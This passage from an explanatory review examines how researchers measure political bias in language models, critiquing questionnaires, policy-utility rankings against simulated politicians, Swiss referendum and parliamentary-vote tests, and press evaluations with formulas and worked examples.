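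Some of this sensitivity comes from setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always give its most probable answer. Suppose "agree" and "disagree" are the only likely answers, and "agree" has a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another. The recorded answer reverses, although the probability has changed by only two percentage points. Repeated sampling at a higher temperature would have shown a much smaller shift.

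In the last experiment, the models responded to each statement in free text, such as a blog post, though the prompt still told them to take a clear stance. GPT-4 classified each text as agreement, disagreement or neither, and its labels almost always matched those of human readers. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

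About two thirds of the changes on the economic axis were from left to right (66.6% for GPT-3.5 and 70.0% for Mistral). This is close to what we would expect if the models had only become less likely to agree, since agreeing is the left-wing answer to about 64% of the economic statements. Most of the changes on the social axis were towards the libertarian side, which also fits this explanation. The free-text answers aren't clearly a more accurate measure, because the models may have been too ready to disagree in them. Human readers found disagreement in 158 of a sample of 200.

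The name "spinning arrow" comes from these results. Every change to the set-up had changed the outcome, so Röttger and colleagues doubted that the compass measured anything fixed in the model. They recommend tests that resemble real use, many variations of the prompt, and claims limited to the setting tested. Their data support limiting the claims better than they support the metaphor, because all twenty tries landed in the libertarian-left quarter, and a freely spinning arrow would have left it at least once.

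### A measure from survey research

Faulborn and colleagues tried to fix the measurement. In political science, an ideology is a set of connected ideas held consistently, so they did not count a model as biased if it agreed with both a statement and its political opposite. They took 27 statements from the World Values Survey, which researchers have used for decades, and added the 62 from the Political Compass Test for comparison. They presented each statement in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a politically reversed version, with ten different openings (one of them blank). Eleven models gave 88,110 responses, mostly in free text, and a trained classifier labelled them.

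For the statements on one side d, left or right, let A, D and N be the numbers of responses that agree, disagree and stay neutral. The score is

$$\text{Bias}_d = \frac{A - D}{A + D + N}, \qquad \text{total bias} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

The total runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with 80% of left-wing statements, disagrees with 10% and stays neutral on 10% has a left score of 0.7. If it agrees with 40% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its right score is −0.1 and its total is −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides and has a total of zero, so a general tendency to agree is no longer measured as a political lean.

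No model was clearly on the right by this measure. The instruction-tuned models were mostly on the left, but none was extreme and GPT-4 was close to the centre. The compass statements exaggerated the lean of GPT-3.5 and the cultural lean of a few others. GPT-3.5 agreed with the compass statement that people who refuse work shouldn't expect support from society, and also with the survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. A researcher who used only one of those statements would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its views on welfare.

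The measured lean of base models depended far more on the prompt's opening. Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when prompted for its opinion and strongly right-wing when prompted to "please respond". Rozado had also found that base models scored near the centre, where their answers were hard to tell from random ones, so their apparent neutrality is weak evidence that the lean begins in later training.

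### Models that avoid the question

Critics also object that questionnaires hide the most common response, which is to decline to take a side. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, asked models how far they agreed with 105 political statements, let them answer freely, and had another model sort the answers. ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking a position in 92.55% of its answers and the small Llama 3.2 1B in 55.02%. Versions the researchers had trained to be liberal or conservative did so far less often (0.42% and 1.66% for ChatGPT). When the ordinary models did take a position, their scores fell between those of the liberal and conservative versions.

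Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the bias of ordinary chat models. This seems right for a user who asks ChatGPT 3.5 for its opinion. But a model that avoids direct questions can still favour one side when it summarises an argument or picks between two policies. Both of the ordinary models in the study are also old and fairly weak.

Newer models seem more willing to take a side. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 disputes, mostly in Asia, the Middle East and eastern Europe. The models nearly always took a side, although many of the questions named two sides in brackets, which discouraged neutrality. Rewording a direct question reversed the answer at least once in 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

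The researchers also supplied counterarguments, reversed the framing and translated the questions into local languages. Across all the methods, 118 of the 216 positions stayed the same. Grok-3-mini's position changed on five issues and Mistral 7B's on 19, so it is too broad to call language models in general unstable.

### The reply: models differ more than phrasings do

Rozado responded to the spinning-arrow charge by arguing that the arrow points in a similar direction across retakes, models and tests. His scores typically varied by about 8% of their average between retakes, even though he wrapped the statements in randomly chosen phrases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he drew new phrases for every statement, and their effects would mostly cancel out over 62 statements. Röttger and colleagues used one phrase for the whole test, which lets its effect build up.

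Another reply, from *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), is that so many matching results must reflect a real bias, even though many of the studies have poor methods. This would be more persuasive if the studies were independent, but in the review of 12 compass studies, ten forced the model to choose one of the given answers and all 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5.

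The best reply is the phrasing experiment by Sakhawat and colleagues. They gave their three questionnaires to seven models with ten different openings, adapted from the ones in the spinning-arrow paper. They then calculated how much of the variation in the 70 scores on each axis came from which model was answering. With y for a single score, ȳₘ for the average of model m and ȳ for the average of all the scores, this share is

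$$\eta^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sum_m 10\,(\bar{y}_m - \bar{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

The share was between 96% and 99% on eight of the nine axes and 73% on the authority axis of SapplyValues. The opening phrase explained 2% or less on every axis. Sakhawat and colleagues also report shares of around 90% from their larger experiment with 26 models. That experiment repeated an identical prompt, so those figures rule out random noise but not an effect of phrasing.

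The 2% includes only the average shift a phrase causes across all seven models. If a phrase pushes one model to the left and another to the right, as "perceive" seems to have done with Mistral and GPT-3.5, the 2% leaves out those opposing shifts. But they can't exceed the remainder, which is at most 4% on eight of the axes and 26% on the authority axis.

The result also does not depend on one unusual model. Grok 4.1 Fast, at +3.0, was the only one of the seven on the economic right, but without it the model's share on the compass's economic axis would fall only from 99% to 96 or 97%.

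Changing the phrase typically moved a model's economic score by 0.1 to 0.4 compass units, compared with the three-unit jumps found in 2024. Newer models may be steadier, which Röttger and colleagues had thought plausible. The long block of fixed instructions around the phrase may also have reduced the effect of changing it.

This answers most of the paraphrase criticism, at least for current models and small changes of wording, but it doesn't answer the criticism of forced answers. The prompt accepted only a code for one of the permitted answers, so a model that would normally have set out both sides couldn't. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence on this point. A panel of three models judged replies from ordinary political conversations and found them predominantly liberal. So forced answers can't be the whole source of the lean, though they may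 well change its size.

### Steady differences and unsteady positions

The share measures how reliably a test separates one model from another, so even a share of 99% would not show that the models as a group are on the left. Because the formula first subtracts the average of all the scores, the share would be the same if a questionnaire placed every model three units too far to the left.

Among the 26 models in the large experiment, Grok 4 was the furthest right on economics in all three questionnaires. It scored −0.4 on the Political Compass, slightly left of centre, but +1.5 on SapplyValues, which is right of centre. On 8Values it was just on the free-market side of the midpoint. A researcher could say with some confidence that Grok 4 is to the right of GPT-5 on economics, but whether it counts as left-wing depends on the questionnaire.

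The ranking of the models also changes somewhat with the questions. Faulborn and colleagues compared the rankings from their survey statements with those from the compass, and Kendall's τ was 0.71 on the economic dimension and 0.6 on the cultural one. This means the two sets of questions put roughly 85% and 80% of model pairs in the same order, respectively. That is enough agreement to separate models that are far apart, but not models that are close together.

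Researchers who still use the compass now tend to claim less for it. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for large comparisons and presents its results only as positions on the compass. This is sensible, but it gives up any claim about the models' politics beyond the compass, which is what most newspaper readers care about.

### Which criticisms apply to policy rankings

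Forced choices between policies avoid several of these problems. They have no agree–disagree scale, so a habit of agreeing has no effect. Averaging over both orders of the options removes most of the effect of a model's preference for one answer letter. The utilities come from a published formula, so the scoring has no secret weights.

A policy ranking is also less sensitive to individual answers because it uses more comparisons. On the compass, one reversed answer changes the score by that statement's weight. In a ranking of 150 policies with the default budget, each policy appears in about 29 comparisons with twenty answers each, or nearly 600 answers, so a small change in the model's probabilities shifts the utility slightly rather than flipping a recorded opinion.

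The objection to forced choices applies fully here, because a model that would otherwise explain the trade-offs between two policies has to pick one or refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always refused. A policy ranking therefore measures what a model chooses when forced to. That is useful to know about a system that makes decisions for people, but less useful for one that mainly writes summaries.

The objection to wording applies here to the policy descriptions, because each policy is described the same way in all of its comparisons. If the description is loaded, for instance because it mentions a spending programme's benefits but not its cost, the policy has that advantage in all 600 answers, and neither swapping the order nor repeating the question removes it. The remedy would be to describe each policy in several ways, including as its supporters and its opponents would, and to fit a separate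 ranking to each set of descriptions.

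## The case that the political centre depends on whom the models are compared with

Even if researchers had one reliable policy ranking for each model, unaffected by wording, they would still have to decide where the centre is before calling a ranking left-wing. On the published plots, the centre comes from a list of American politicians, and a different list would have moved it.

Mazeika and colleagues describe their list simply as real-world political entities. Besides presidents and party figures, their plot includes Liz Cheney, Joe Manchin, Kyrsten Sinema, Rand Paul, Ron DeSantis and Andrew Yang, who has never held elected office. Each counts once, however many people voted for them. All are American, as are the policies, so nobody on the list represents the many people who use these models in other countries.

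Mazeika and colleagues and Phan and colleagues both caution that the axes have no predefined meaning. Yet Mazeika and colleagues treat a retrained model's move towards the middle of the plot as a visible reduction in political bias, and Phan and colleagues call their own retrained model's preferences more centrist. Both descriptions seem to assume that a neutral model would be in the middle. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) had already raised the underlying problem in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, where they note that it is unclear which group a model should agree with.

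### Where the zero comes from

In a standard principal component analysis, a model's position on the first component is

$$z(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{136} w_i\,(u_i - m_i)$$

Here uᵢ is the model's utility for policy i, mᵢ is the average utility of that policy among the reference entities, and wᵢ is the policy's weight on the component. Anyone whose ranking matches the average gets a score of zero. Phan and colleagues don't explicitly say that they subtract the average, but their published coordinates fit this. The eleven politicians they list, out of 38 entities, average about −0.3.

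The five leading Democrats in that list (Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Warren, Harris and Biden, counting Sanders as a Democrat) average −10.5. The five Republicans (Romney, Trump, McConnell, Greene and Cruz) average +10.1. The table sets the zero at each of these averages in turn and keeps the same axis.

| Model | Published zero | Zero at the Democrats' average | Zero at the Republicans' average |
|---|---|---|---|
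| Qwen3-14B | −8.1 | +2.4 | −18.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 | +2.5 | −18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 | +5.5 | −15.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 | +13.5 | −7.1 |

Measured against these Democrats alone, GPT-5.5 is slightly right of centre. Measured against the Republicans alone, even Grok 4.3 is on the left.

Nobody would define the centre of American politics by one party, but smaller changes to the comparison group also move the zero. Replacing a typical Democrat among the 38 with a typical Republican would move it about 0.54 units to the right. Six such replacements would move it 3.3 units, enough to put Grok 4.3 just left of centre. A model at −8.0 would still not be centrist.

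The choice of zero can also change whether an attempt to fix a model appears to have worked. Phan and colleagues' retraining moved Qwen3-14B from −8.1 to −5.0, which brought it closer to the centre if the centre lies to the right of about −6.6. If the Democrats' average is taken as the centre, the same retraining more than doubled the model's distance from it, from 2.4 to 5.5.

### The axis depends on the population and the list

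The argument so far has held the axis fixed, which understates how much the plot depends on the reference population. A new population would also change the weights that define the axis, because a policy gets a large weight only if the population's members disagree about it.

In the invented table of Ana, Ben and Cleo, the three economic policies counted equally towards the first component. A model that rated the insurance policy 1.5, as Ana did, and everything else 0 would score about 0.9, which is mildly left-wing. If all three people instead lived in a country where everyone supports public insurance, and each rated the policy 1.5, its weight would fall to zero. The model's score would then also be zero, even though its ratings had not changed.

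The list of policies has a similar effect. If the table contained three versions of the minimum-wage policy instead of one, three of the five policies on the first component would be about wages. A model that agreed with Ana about wages and was indifferent to the rest would then be 60% of the way from the zero to Ana, instead of a third. On the real list, a category with many entries on which the parties disagree has more influence on the axis, whether or not voters care much about it.

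### Indifferent models and models with mixed views

Someone with strong opinions can still have a position near zero, because the position is an average of their opinions along one axis. In the invented table, Ben was indifferent to all three economic policies and scored zero. Someone who gave the minimum wage 1.5 and public insurance −1.5, and didn't care about the tax, would also score zero.

How far real data suffer from the problem depends partly on whether the researchers standardised each list of utilities, giving it an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Phan and colleagues' description leaves this unclear, but two pieces of evidence suggest that the lists were at least on a similar scale. First, Mazeika and colleagues report fitted utilities on a scale of −3 to 3, about what standardising would produce. Second, the published coordinates are about the size expected from standardised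 lists. The squares in a standardised list of 136 utilities add up to 136, so the entities' average squared distance from their common centre cannot exceed 136. The squared first coordinates of the eleven listed politicians average 97. If these politicians are typical, and the first component holds 76.6% of the variation, the average squared distance is about 127, close to the limit. This evidence is circumstantial, but it would be a surprising coincidence if the lists had a quite different scale.

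Standardising can make an indifferent model look like one with firm centrist views. A model that answered at random would have small, meaningless differences between its utilities, and standardising would enlarge them to the same size as anyone else's. Since these differences have no particular political direction, the model would usually land within two units of zero on the plot, as long as the average politician's ranking was balanced between the two sides' policies.

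Held-out accuracy, the share of unseen choices that the utilities predict, identifies a model that chooses at random, but it does not distinguish a moderate from a model with strong but unpartisan views. One can tell those two apart by estimating how much of a model's ranking the plot captures. If the lists are standardised and the average politician's ranking is fairly flat, the two published coordinates account for about 84% of the simulated Ted Cruz's ranking, 50% of GPT-5.5's, 25% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 7% of Grok 4.3's. These rough figures suggest that Grok 4.3 is near the middle mainly because its ranking follows something other than the disagreement between the parties, though the plot does not show what.

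Counting refusals as ties can make a model look more moderate, because a policy it always refused to judge would end up in the middle of its ranking. An extreme partisan whose 136 utilities are all +1 or −1 and line up perfectly with equal weights on the axis would have a coordinate 11.7 units from zero. If it refused every question about half the policies, the utilities of those policies would become zero and the coordinate would fall to 5.8. Standardising would then stretch the remaining utilities and bring the coordinate back up to 8.2, so the partisan would still look more moderate, but by less than the raw utilities imply. Claude Opus 4.7 refused only sometimes, and its −5.0 can't be corrected precisely without knowing which policies it refused.

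### Politicians have more tightly packaged views than voters

Politicians are also an unusual reference population because their positions on different issues are closely linked. They belong to parties, and someone who knows a politician's position on abortion can usually guess their position on guns and taxes. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that opinions on different issues were much more closely correlated among candidates for Congress than among ordinary Americans.

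Voters who give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers may hold middling views on most issues, answer more or less at random, or have firm views that fit no single left–right line. Anthony Fowler and colleagues developed a method to tell these cases apart in *Moderates* (2023). They concluded that many Americans who give mixed answers have genuine views in the middle of the left–right line.

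If that is right, the left–right axis is a reasonable summary of many voters, but politicians are a poor guide to where voters fall on it. Of the eleven listed politicians, five lie between −11.6 and −9.4, five lie between +9.5 and +10.6, and only Tulsi Gabbard, at −1.0, is in the wide gap between them. The zero point is an average of two distant groups and describes almost none of the politicians, while a good part of the electorate probably belongs in the gap.

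Claude Opus 4.7 is also in that gap. At −5.0 it is more moderate than any of the five Democrats, but it could be close to a typical Democratic voter or well to the left of one. Politicians' coordinates can't show which is true, so other researchers compare models with surveys and referendums.

The close correlation among politicians' opinions also inflates the share of variation that the first component explains. That share is 76.6% among the simulated entities and would very likely be much lower among voters. Knowing that a politician is on the left helps predict many of that politician's 136 opinions, but it is much less informative to know this about a voter, or about a model whose ranking the plot only partly captures.

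### The politicians are simulations

Because Llama 3.3 70B answered for all the politicians, the quality of its imitations affects both the zero and the scale.

The evidence that Mazeika and colleagues offer for the imitations is a comparison of the simulations with one another. It is tempting to read the reported figures (0.98 for Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, 0.13 for Sanders and Trump) as correlations between policy rankings, but the second is hard to reconcile with the plot. For two standardised lists of N utilities with correlation r, the squared distance between them is

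$$d^2 = 2N(1 - r)$$

On the 2026 plot, the simulated Sanders and Trump are 21.1 units apart on the first component and 2.0 on the second, so the squared distance between them (d²) is at least 449. With 136 policies, the correlation between them (r) can then be no higher than −0.65, far from +0.13.

The most likely explanation is that the published correlations come from the general list of outcomes. In the sample prompt printed beside them, the simulated Joe Biden must choose between saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion and saving a child from terminal illness. Sanders and Trump would presumably agree on that, and on many similar questions, so their correlation would be positive even if they disagreed about nearly every policy. In that case the correlations provide little evidence about whether Llama can simulate the politicians' views on policy. They do suggest that the names affected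 Llama's answers, since otherwise the correlations would have been near 1 for every pair.

Testing the imitations properly would require the politicians' own positions. Some of the policies in this line of research, such as the Equality Act, are bills the House of Representatives has voted on, so one could count how often the simulated members' choices match the real members' votes. These votes would cover only some of the policies, and presidents and party platforms would need other evidence, but this test would be far better than comparing Llama's imitations with each other.

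The most worrying errors for the zero are those that all the simulated politicians share. Llama 3.3 70B, which produces the simulations, is also one of the models on the 2025 plot. If some of its own preferences affect every politician it simulates, the average of the simulations moves towards Llama and models that resemble it. Since these models tend to be on the left, the zero would be too far left, and the models would look more moderate than they would beside real politicians. If Llama instead exaggerated the partisanship of both parties equally, the zero would hardly move, but the parties would be too far apart, and every model would look closer to the middle relative to them.

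The politicians' simulated views can also be out of date. This is most obvious for Gabbard, the only listed politician near zero, because Llama's training data end before she joined the Republican Party.

### What survives a change of zero

Defenders of the plots can reply that the interesting results never depended on the zero. The gap between two positions is

$$z(u) - z(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{136} w_i\,(u_i - v_i)$$

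The averages mᵢ no longer appear, so the choice of zero does not affect the distance between a model and a politician on a fixed axis. GPT-5.5 is 2.5 units from the average of the five Democrats and 18.1 from that of the five Republicans. For Claude Opus 4.7 the distances are 5.5 and 15.1, and for Grok 4.3 they are 13.5 and 7.1. A statement such as "three of the four models are closer to these Democrats than to these Republicans" does not depend on where the centre is placed.

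Phan and colleagues use much the same idea in a different test that measures how a model values the lives of various groups relative to an anchor group. They report the spread across the groups as well as the distance from the anchor, because the spread depends less on which group is the anchor.

The reply works against the complaint about the zero, but less well against the complaint about the population, because a new population would bring a new axis, and distances change with the axis. Refitting the first component to the five Democrats alone, using only the two published coordinates for each, gives a rough demonstration. The new axis runs mostly along the old second component, with Ocasio-Cortez at +2.3 and Biden at −3.7. GPT-5.5 is at −2.9, between Harris and Biden. Claude Opus 4.7 is at −5.1 and Grok 4.3 at −6.2, so they are 1.1 units apart, compared with 8.0 on the published axis.

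This new axis describes what divides prominent Democrats well but not what divides Americans, so the published axis is better for questions about the two parties. The choice of reference population is arbitrary only to a limited extent, because any population with a fair number of both Democrats and Republicans will probably produce an axis that separates them, and GPT-5.5 will probably be nearer the Democrats on it. Calling GPT-5.5 "left of centre" also requires deciding whose centre counts, which can't be calculated from the same data.

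### Neutrality standards that name no population

Phan and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position, and suggest that developers might prefer to target the views of a representative citizens' assembly. Their own list of manipulative techniques also requires some such standard. It includes false balance, which means presenting a consensus view and a fringe view as equally valid, and claiming a consensus that doesn't exist. A judge can't identify either technique without knowing which views are consensus and which are fringe, and on policy questions that depends on whose views are counted.

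The United States government has set a standard of neutrality without saying whom the models should be compared with. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, made ideological neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. It calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as one example. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 guidance, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, such as model cards and acceptable-use policies.

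Neither document names a group of people whose views define the centre. The order's test for developers concerns what they intended and disclosed, which a policy ranking does not measure. GPT-5.5 could comply despite scoring −8.0 if that score came from ordinary web text that nobody had selected for its politics. A developer who secretly trained the model towards Republican positions until it scored zero, the centre of the plot, could be in breach.

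## Whether policy rankings, questionnaires and written answers agree

Using a different kind of test could change the models' answers, whereas using a different reference population only moves the centre of the plot. A person who prefers Democratic policies will probably also give left-of-centre answers to a questionnaire, vote for left-of-centre proposals, and perhaps write a better essay for that side. If language models are consistent in this way, a policy ranking is a guide to the rest of their political output; otherwise it shows only how they choose between policies.

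Few researchers have given the same models more than one kind of test, so most comparisons have to combine results from different teams. The clearest exception comes from Switzerland.

### A questionnaire and 48 referendums

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss voting advice application and had them vote on real Swiss referendums.

The application, Smartvote, has 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Respondents answer yes (scored as 100), rather yes (75), rather no (25) or no (0). Barmettler put the questions to 72 models in German, together with Smartvote's arguments for and against, and analysed 66 of them, mainly leaving out models that refused too often. The comparison group was 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. They had answered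 the questions themselves before the 2023 election, so nobody had to simulate them. If a is the model's answer to a question and b is the party's, their agreement is

$$\text{agreement} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (a-b)^2}{100^2}\right)$$

For the referendums, Barmettler had nine leading models from nine companies vote yes or no on 48 federal proposals that Swiss citizens had decided between March 2021 and March 2026. The main analysis uses the short German summaries from the government's information booklets. Given these summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the proposals, which left eight models. Swiss parties publish recommendations before each vote, and agreement is the share of a party's recommendations that a model's votes matched.

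From left to right, the six main parties are the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Centre, the FDP (a pro-business liberal party) and the Swiss People's Party. For each model, Barmettler correlated this order with the model's agreement with each party. If d is the difference between a party's place from left to right and its place from lowest to highest agreement, Spearman's correlation for six parties is

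$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

A model whose agreement falls steadily from left to right scores −1. The eight models averaged −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 in the referendums.

In the referendums, most models' agreement was highest around the Centre and the FDP, so the positive figure doesn't mean that they voted with the right. A hypothetical model whose agreement with the six parties, from left to right, is 50%, 45%, 60%, 75%, 70% and 48% would have a ρ of +0.26, even though it agrees most with the Centre. On Smartvote, the average model agreed with the Social Democrats four percentage points more than with the Centre, but in the referendums it agreed 22 points more with the Centre.

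A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict whether it would vote more with the Social Democrats or with the Swiss People's Party (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55). Barmettler concludes that the familiar left-of-centre lean depends on how it is measured and may not extend to concrete decisions.

### Why agreement moved to the centre

Although only eight models were tested, the evidence for the shift is fairly strong. The test Barmettler used gives p = 0.008 for eight pairs only if every model moved in the same direction. The evidence that questionnaire answers don't predict votes is much weaker. With eight models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.8 to +0.6. The models' Smartvote positions were also so close together that there was little variation from which to predict votes.

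The change of scale makes the sizes of the shifts hard to interpret. If a model answers "rather yes" to every question and a party answers "rather no", their agreement on Smartvote is 75%. If both had to choose between yes and no, it would be zero. Between the two instruments, agreement fell by 37 points with the Social Democrats and by 6 with the FDP, but some of this comes from the scoring. Barmettler argues that the scale can lower agreement but can't reverse its direction, which seems right for a reversal this large.

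A more serious problem is that two of the eight models rejected almost everything. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals on which yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those on which yes was the conservative vote. Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. Suppose a model votes yes on a share y of proposals without regard to their content, and a party recommends yes on a share p. Their expected agreement is

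$$A = yp + (1-y)(1-p)$$

If a left-wing party recommends yes on 60% of proposals and a centre-right party on 40%, a model that has no view on the proposals but votes yes on 6% of them will agree with the left-wing party 41% of the time and the centre-right party 59% of the time. It will therefore look centre-right. According to Barmettler, Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more often, so this effect probably contributes to the scores of Grok and Mistral.

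The share of yes votes can't explain the results for the other six models. Their shares were between 45% and 65%, and at 50% the formula gives the same agreement with every party. These six models also all moved in the same direction, and the same test without Grok and Mistral gives p = 0.03. Barmettler's favoured explanation, a general aversion to change once a proposal has concrete trade-offs, therefore fits those two extreme models better than the group.

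Some of the six models may have memorised the results instead. GPT-5.4's votes matched the outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums, so its rate of agreement with any party is almost the same as the rate at which that party was on the winning side. In Switzerland, the parties near the centre win most often. Memorised outcomes could therefore explain the shift in a model that matches the outcomes this closely, although Barmettler maintains that they could not.

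The distinction between "abstract" and "concrete" instruments is also unclear, because the abstract ones can ask about specific policies, such as a minimum wage of 4,000 francs. The Smartvote questions came with arguments on both sides and the short referendum summaries did not, but when Barmettler gave the models longer texts, including ones with arguments, between 81% and 96% of their votes stayed the same. The subjects of the two sets of questions may matter as much as how concrete the questions are.

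Even the Smartvote answers alone place the models closest to different parties depending on how they are analysed. The models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, but on a two-dimensional map of the legislators, the models' average position was closest to the Green Liberals and the Centre. The map captures only two thirds of the variation among legislators, so the discrepancy probably comes from the third it leaves out.

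Some models voted differently when the question was translated. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Mistral can therefore be described as opposed to change when asked in German, but not in all four languages.

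### Votes on parliamentary motions

Barmettler's explanation implies that models should shift to the right on any test with concrete trade-offs, in any country. Parliamentary motions partly test this, because they are also real proposals with recorded party votes. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They showed the models only the clauses that propose an action, because the preambles argue for the motion.

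In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. This is the opposite of what Barmettler's explanation predicts, though a clause proposing government action need not mention its cost. The models are also at least a generation older than Barmettler's. They were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and several small open-weight models, including one built for Norwegian and one for Spanish.

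A tendency to vote yes could produce some of this agreement. A model that voted for 90% of motions regardless of content would agree 66% of the time with a party that supported 70% of them, and 42% of the time with a party that supported 40%. The agreement scores don't correct for this, so they would be higher for left-wing parties wherever those parties supported more motions.

Chen and colleagues also placed the models on the scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10 on economics and on culture. They used the parties to learn which votes go with which ratings, then estimated the models' ratings from their votes. In the Netherlands, the models came out at about 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on culture, while progressive Dutch parties were at about 1 to 2 on culture. The Dutch ratings therefore don't fit "liberal-progressive",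 Chen and colleagues' summary for all three countries. In Norway, the models were closer to the progressive parties.

Here again, the models look left-wing when measured by their agreement with parties, but close to the middle when placed on a map. Noise may partly explain this. A model that voted like the Greens on half the motions and at random on the rest would still agree with the Greens more than with anyone else, but it would land about halfway between the Greens and the centre of the map. Several of the small models were uncertain about many of their votes.

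In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the models the same motions but said that a particular party had proposed them. If a model supported 60 of 100 motions with no party named and 45 when they were attributed to Vox, a Spanish far-right party, the effect would be −15 percentage points. Across the three countries, the clearest negative effects were for right-wing parties, especially with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. The models may have been reacting to the party itself, or they may have used its name to infer the purpose of a vague motion. In either case, naming the sponsor can change the vote on the same proposal, which is a reason to leave party names out of policy descriptions.

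*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on a different task, predicting how members of the European Parliament had voted. The models were more accurate for left-wing and centrist groups. American policy plots could be affected too, because they use a model's imitations of politicians as reference points, and these may be more accurate for one side than the other.

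### The newest models on American questions

The Washington Post's June 2026 test included some of the models that Phan and colleagues ranked. The Post sorted six models' answers to political questions by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. Answers were limited to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased*. The shares in the table come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The policy positions are the first-component coordinates from Phan and colleagues, where Democrats have negative values.

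| Model | Policy position | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 70% |
| Arya (from Gab, a right-wing social network) | not tested | 50% |
| Claude Opus | −5.0 (version 4.7) | 43% (version 4.8) |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | excluded for refusals | 7% |

Both tests put GPT-5.5 furthest left, then Claude, then Grok. This is weak evidence that the tests agree, because they would put three models in the same order by chance one time in six. Claude and Grok also scored almost the same in the Post's test. The published shares are all consistent with a set of 30 questions, and if there were 30, the two models differed by one answer.

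The change of version is another reason for doubt, because Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. Opus 4.7's share of one-sided answers might therefore have been higher than the 43% in the table.

Grok 4.3 ranks policies slightly to the right of the politicians' average, but in the Post's test it gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. One possible reason for the difference is that Grok's views don't match either party's. It gave a right-only answer on transgender rights, while many of its other answers leaned left, and the plot of politicians captures only a small part of its policy ranking. With mixed views like these, Grok could score on either side of zero, depending on the questions.

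The Post's labels may also count some widely shared views as left-wing. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, but opposing conquest is not a distinctively left-wing view in the United States. The Decoder similarly objects that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. A list with many such questions would make almost any model look left-wing.

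Gemini 3.1 Pro has no policy ranking because it refused forced choices, but it presented both sides in 93% of its short answers for the Post. It seems to describe disputes more readily than it decides them, which a forced choice can miss. Its refusal rate also varies with the text it is given. In Barmettler's referendums, Gemini refused 98% of the short German summaries but only 13% of the full texts. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* also reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes.

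Role-play results are closer to the policy rankings. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had eight models role-play 20 political situations, such as a workplace vote on a union, in four stages of rising pressure. Three judge models rated how strongly each answer expressed five liberal and five conservative values, and the ratings produced a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between +25 and +39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between situations that this average was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.27).

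Zero is a questionable midpoint, because the judges gave +15.5 to a sample answer that Khetan and Khetan had written to be balanced. Measured from that score, the seven models are still on the left, at +9 to +23, but Grok is clearly on the right, at −23. The pressure also made the models take firmer positions without moving most of them left or right. Their commitment to a stance, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.1 under direct questions to 4.5 in the role-play. The average political score changed by only 0.6 points between the first and last stages. At least in this setting, pushing the models to decide mostly revealed leanings they already had.

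### Tests of equal treatment

In some tests, the researcher makes the same kind of request on behalf of each political side and compares the two answers. This avoids having to define the political centre or use politicians or voters as the standard.

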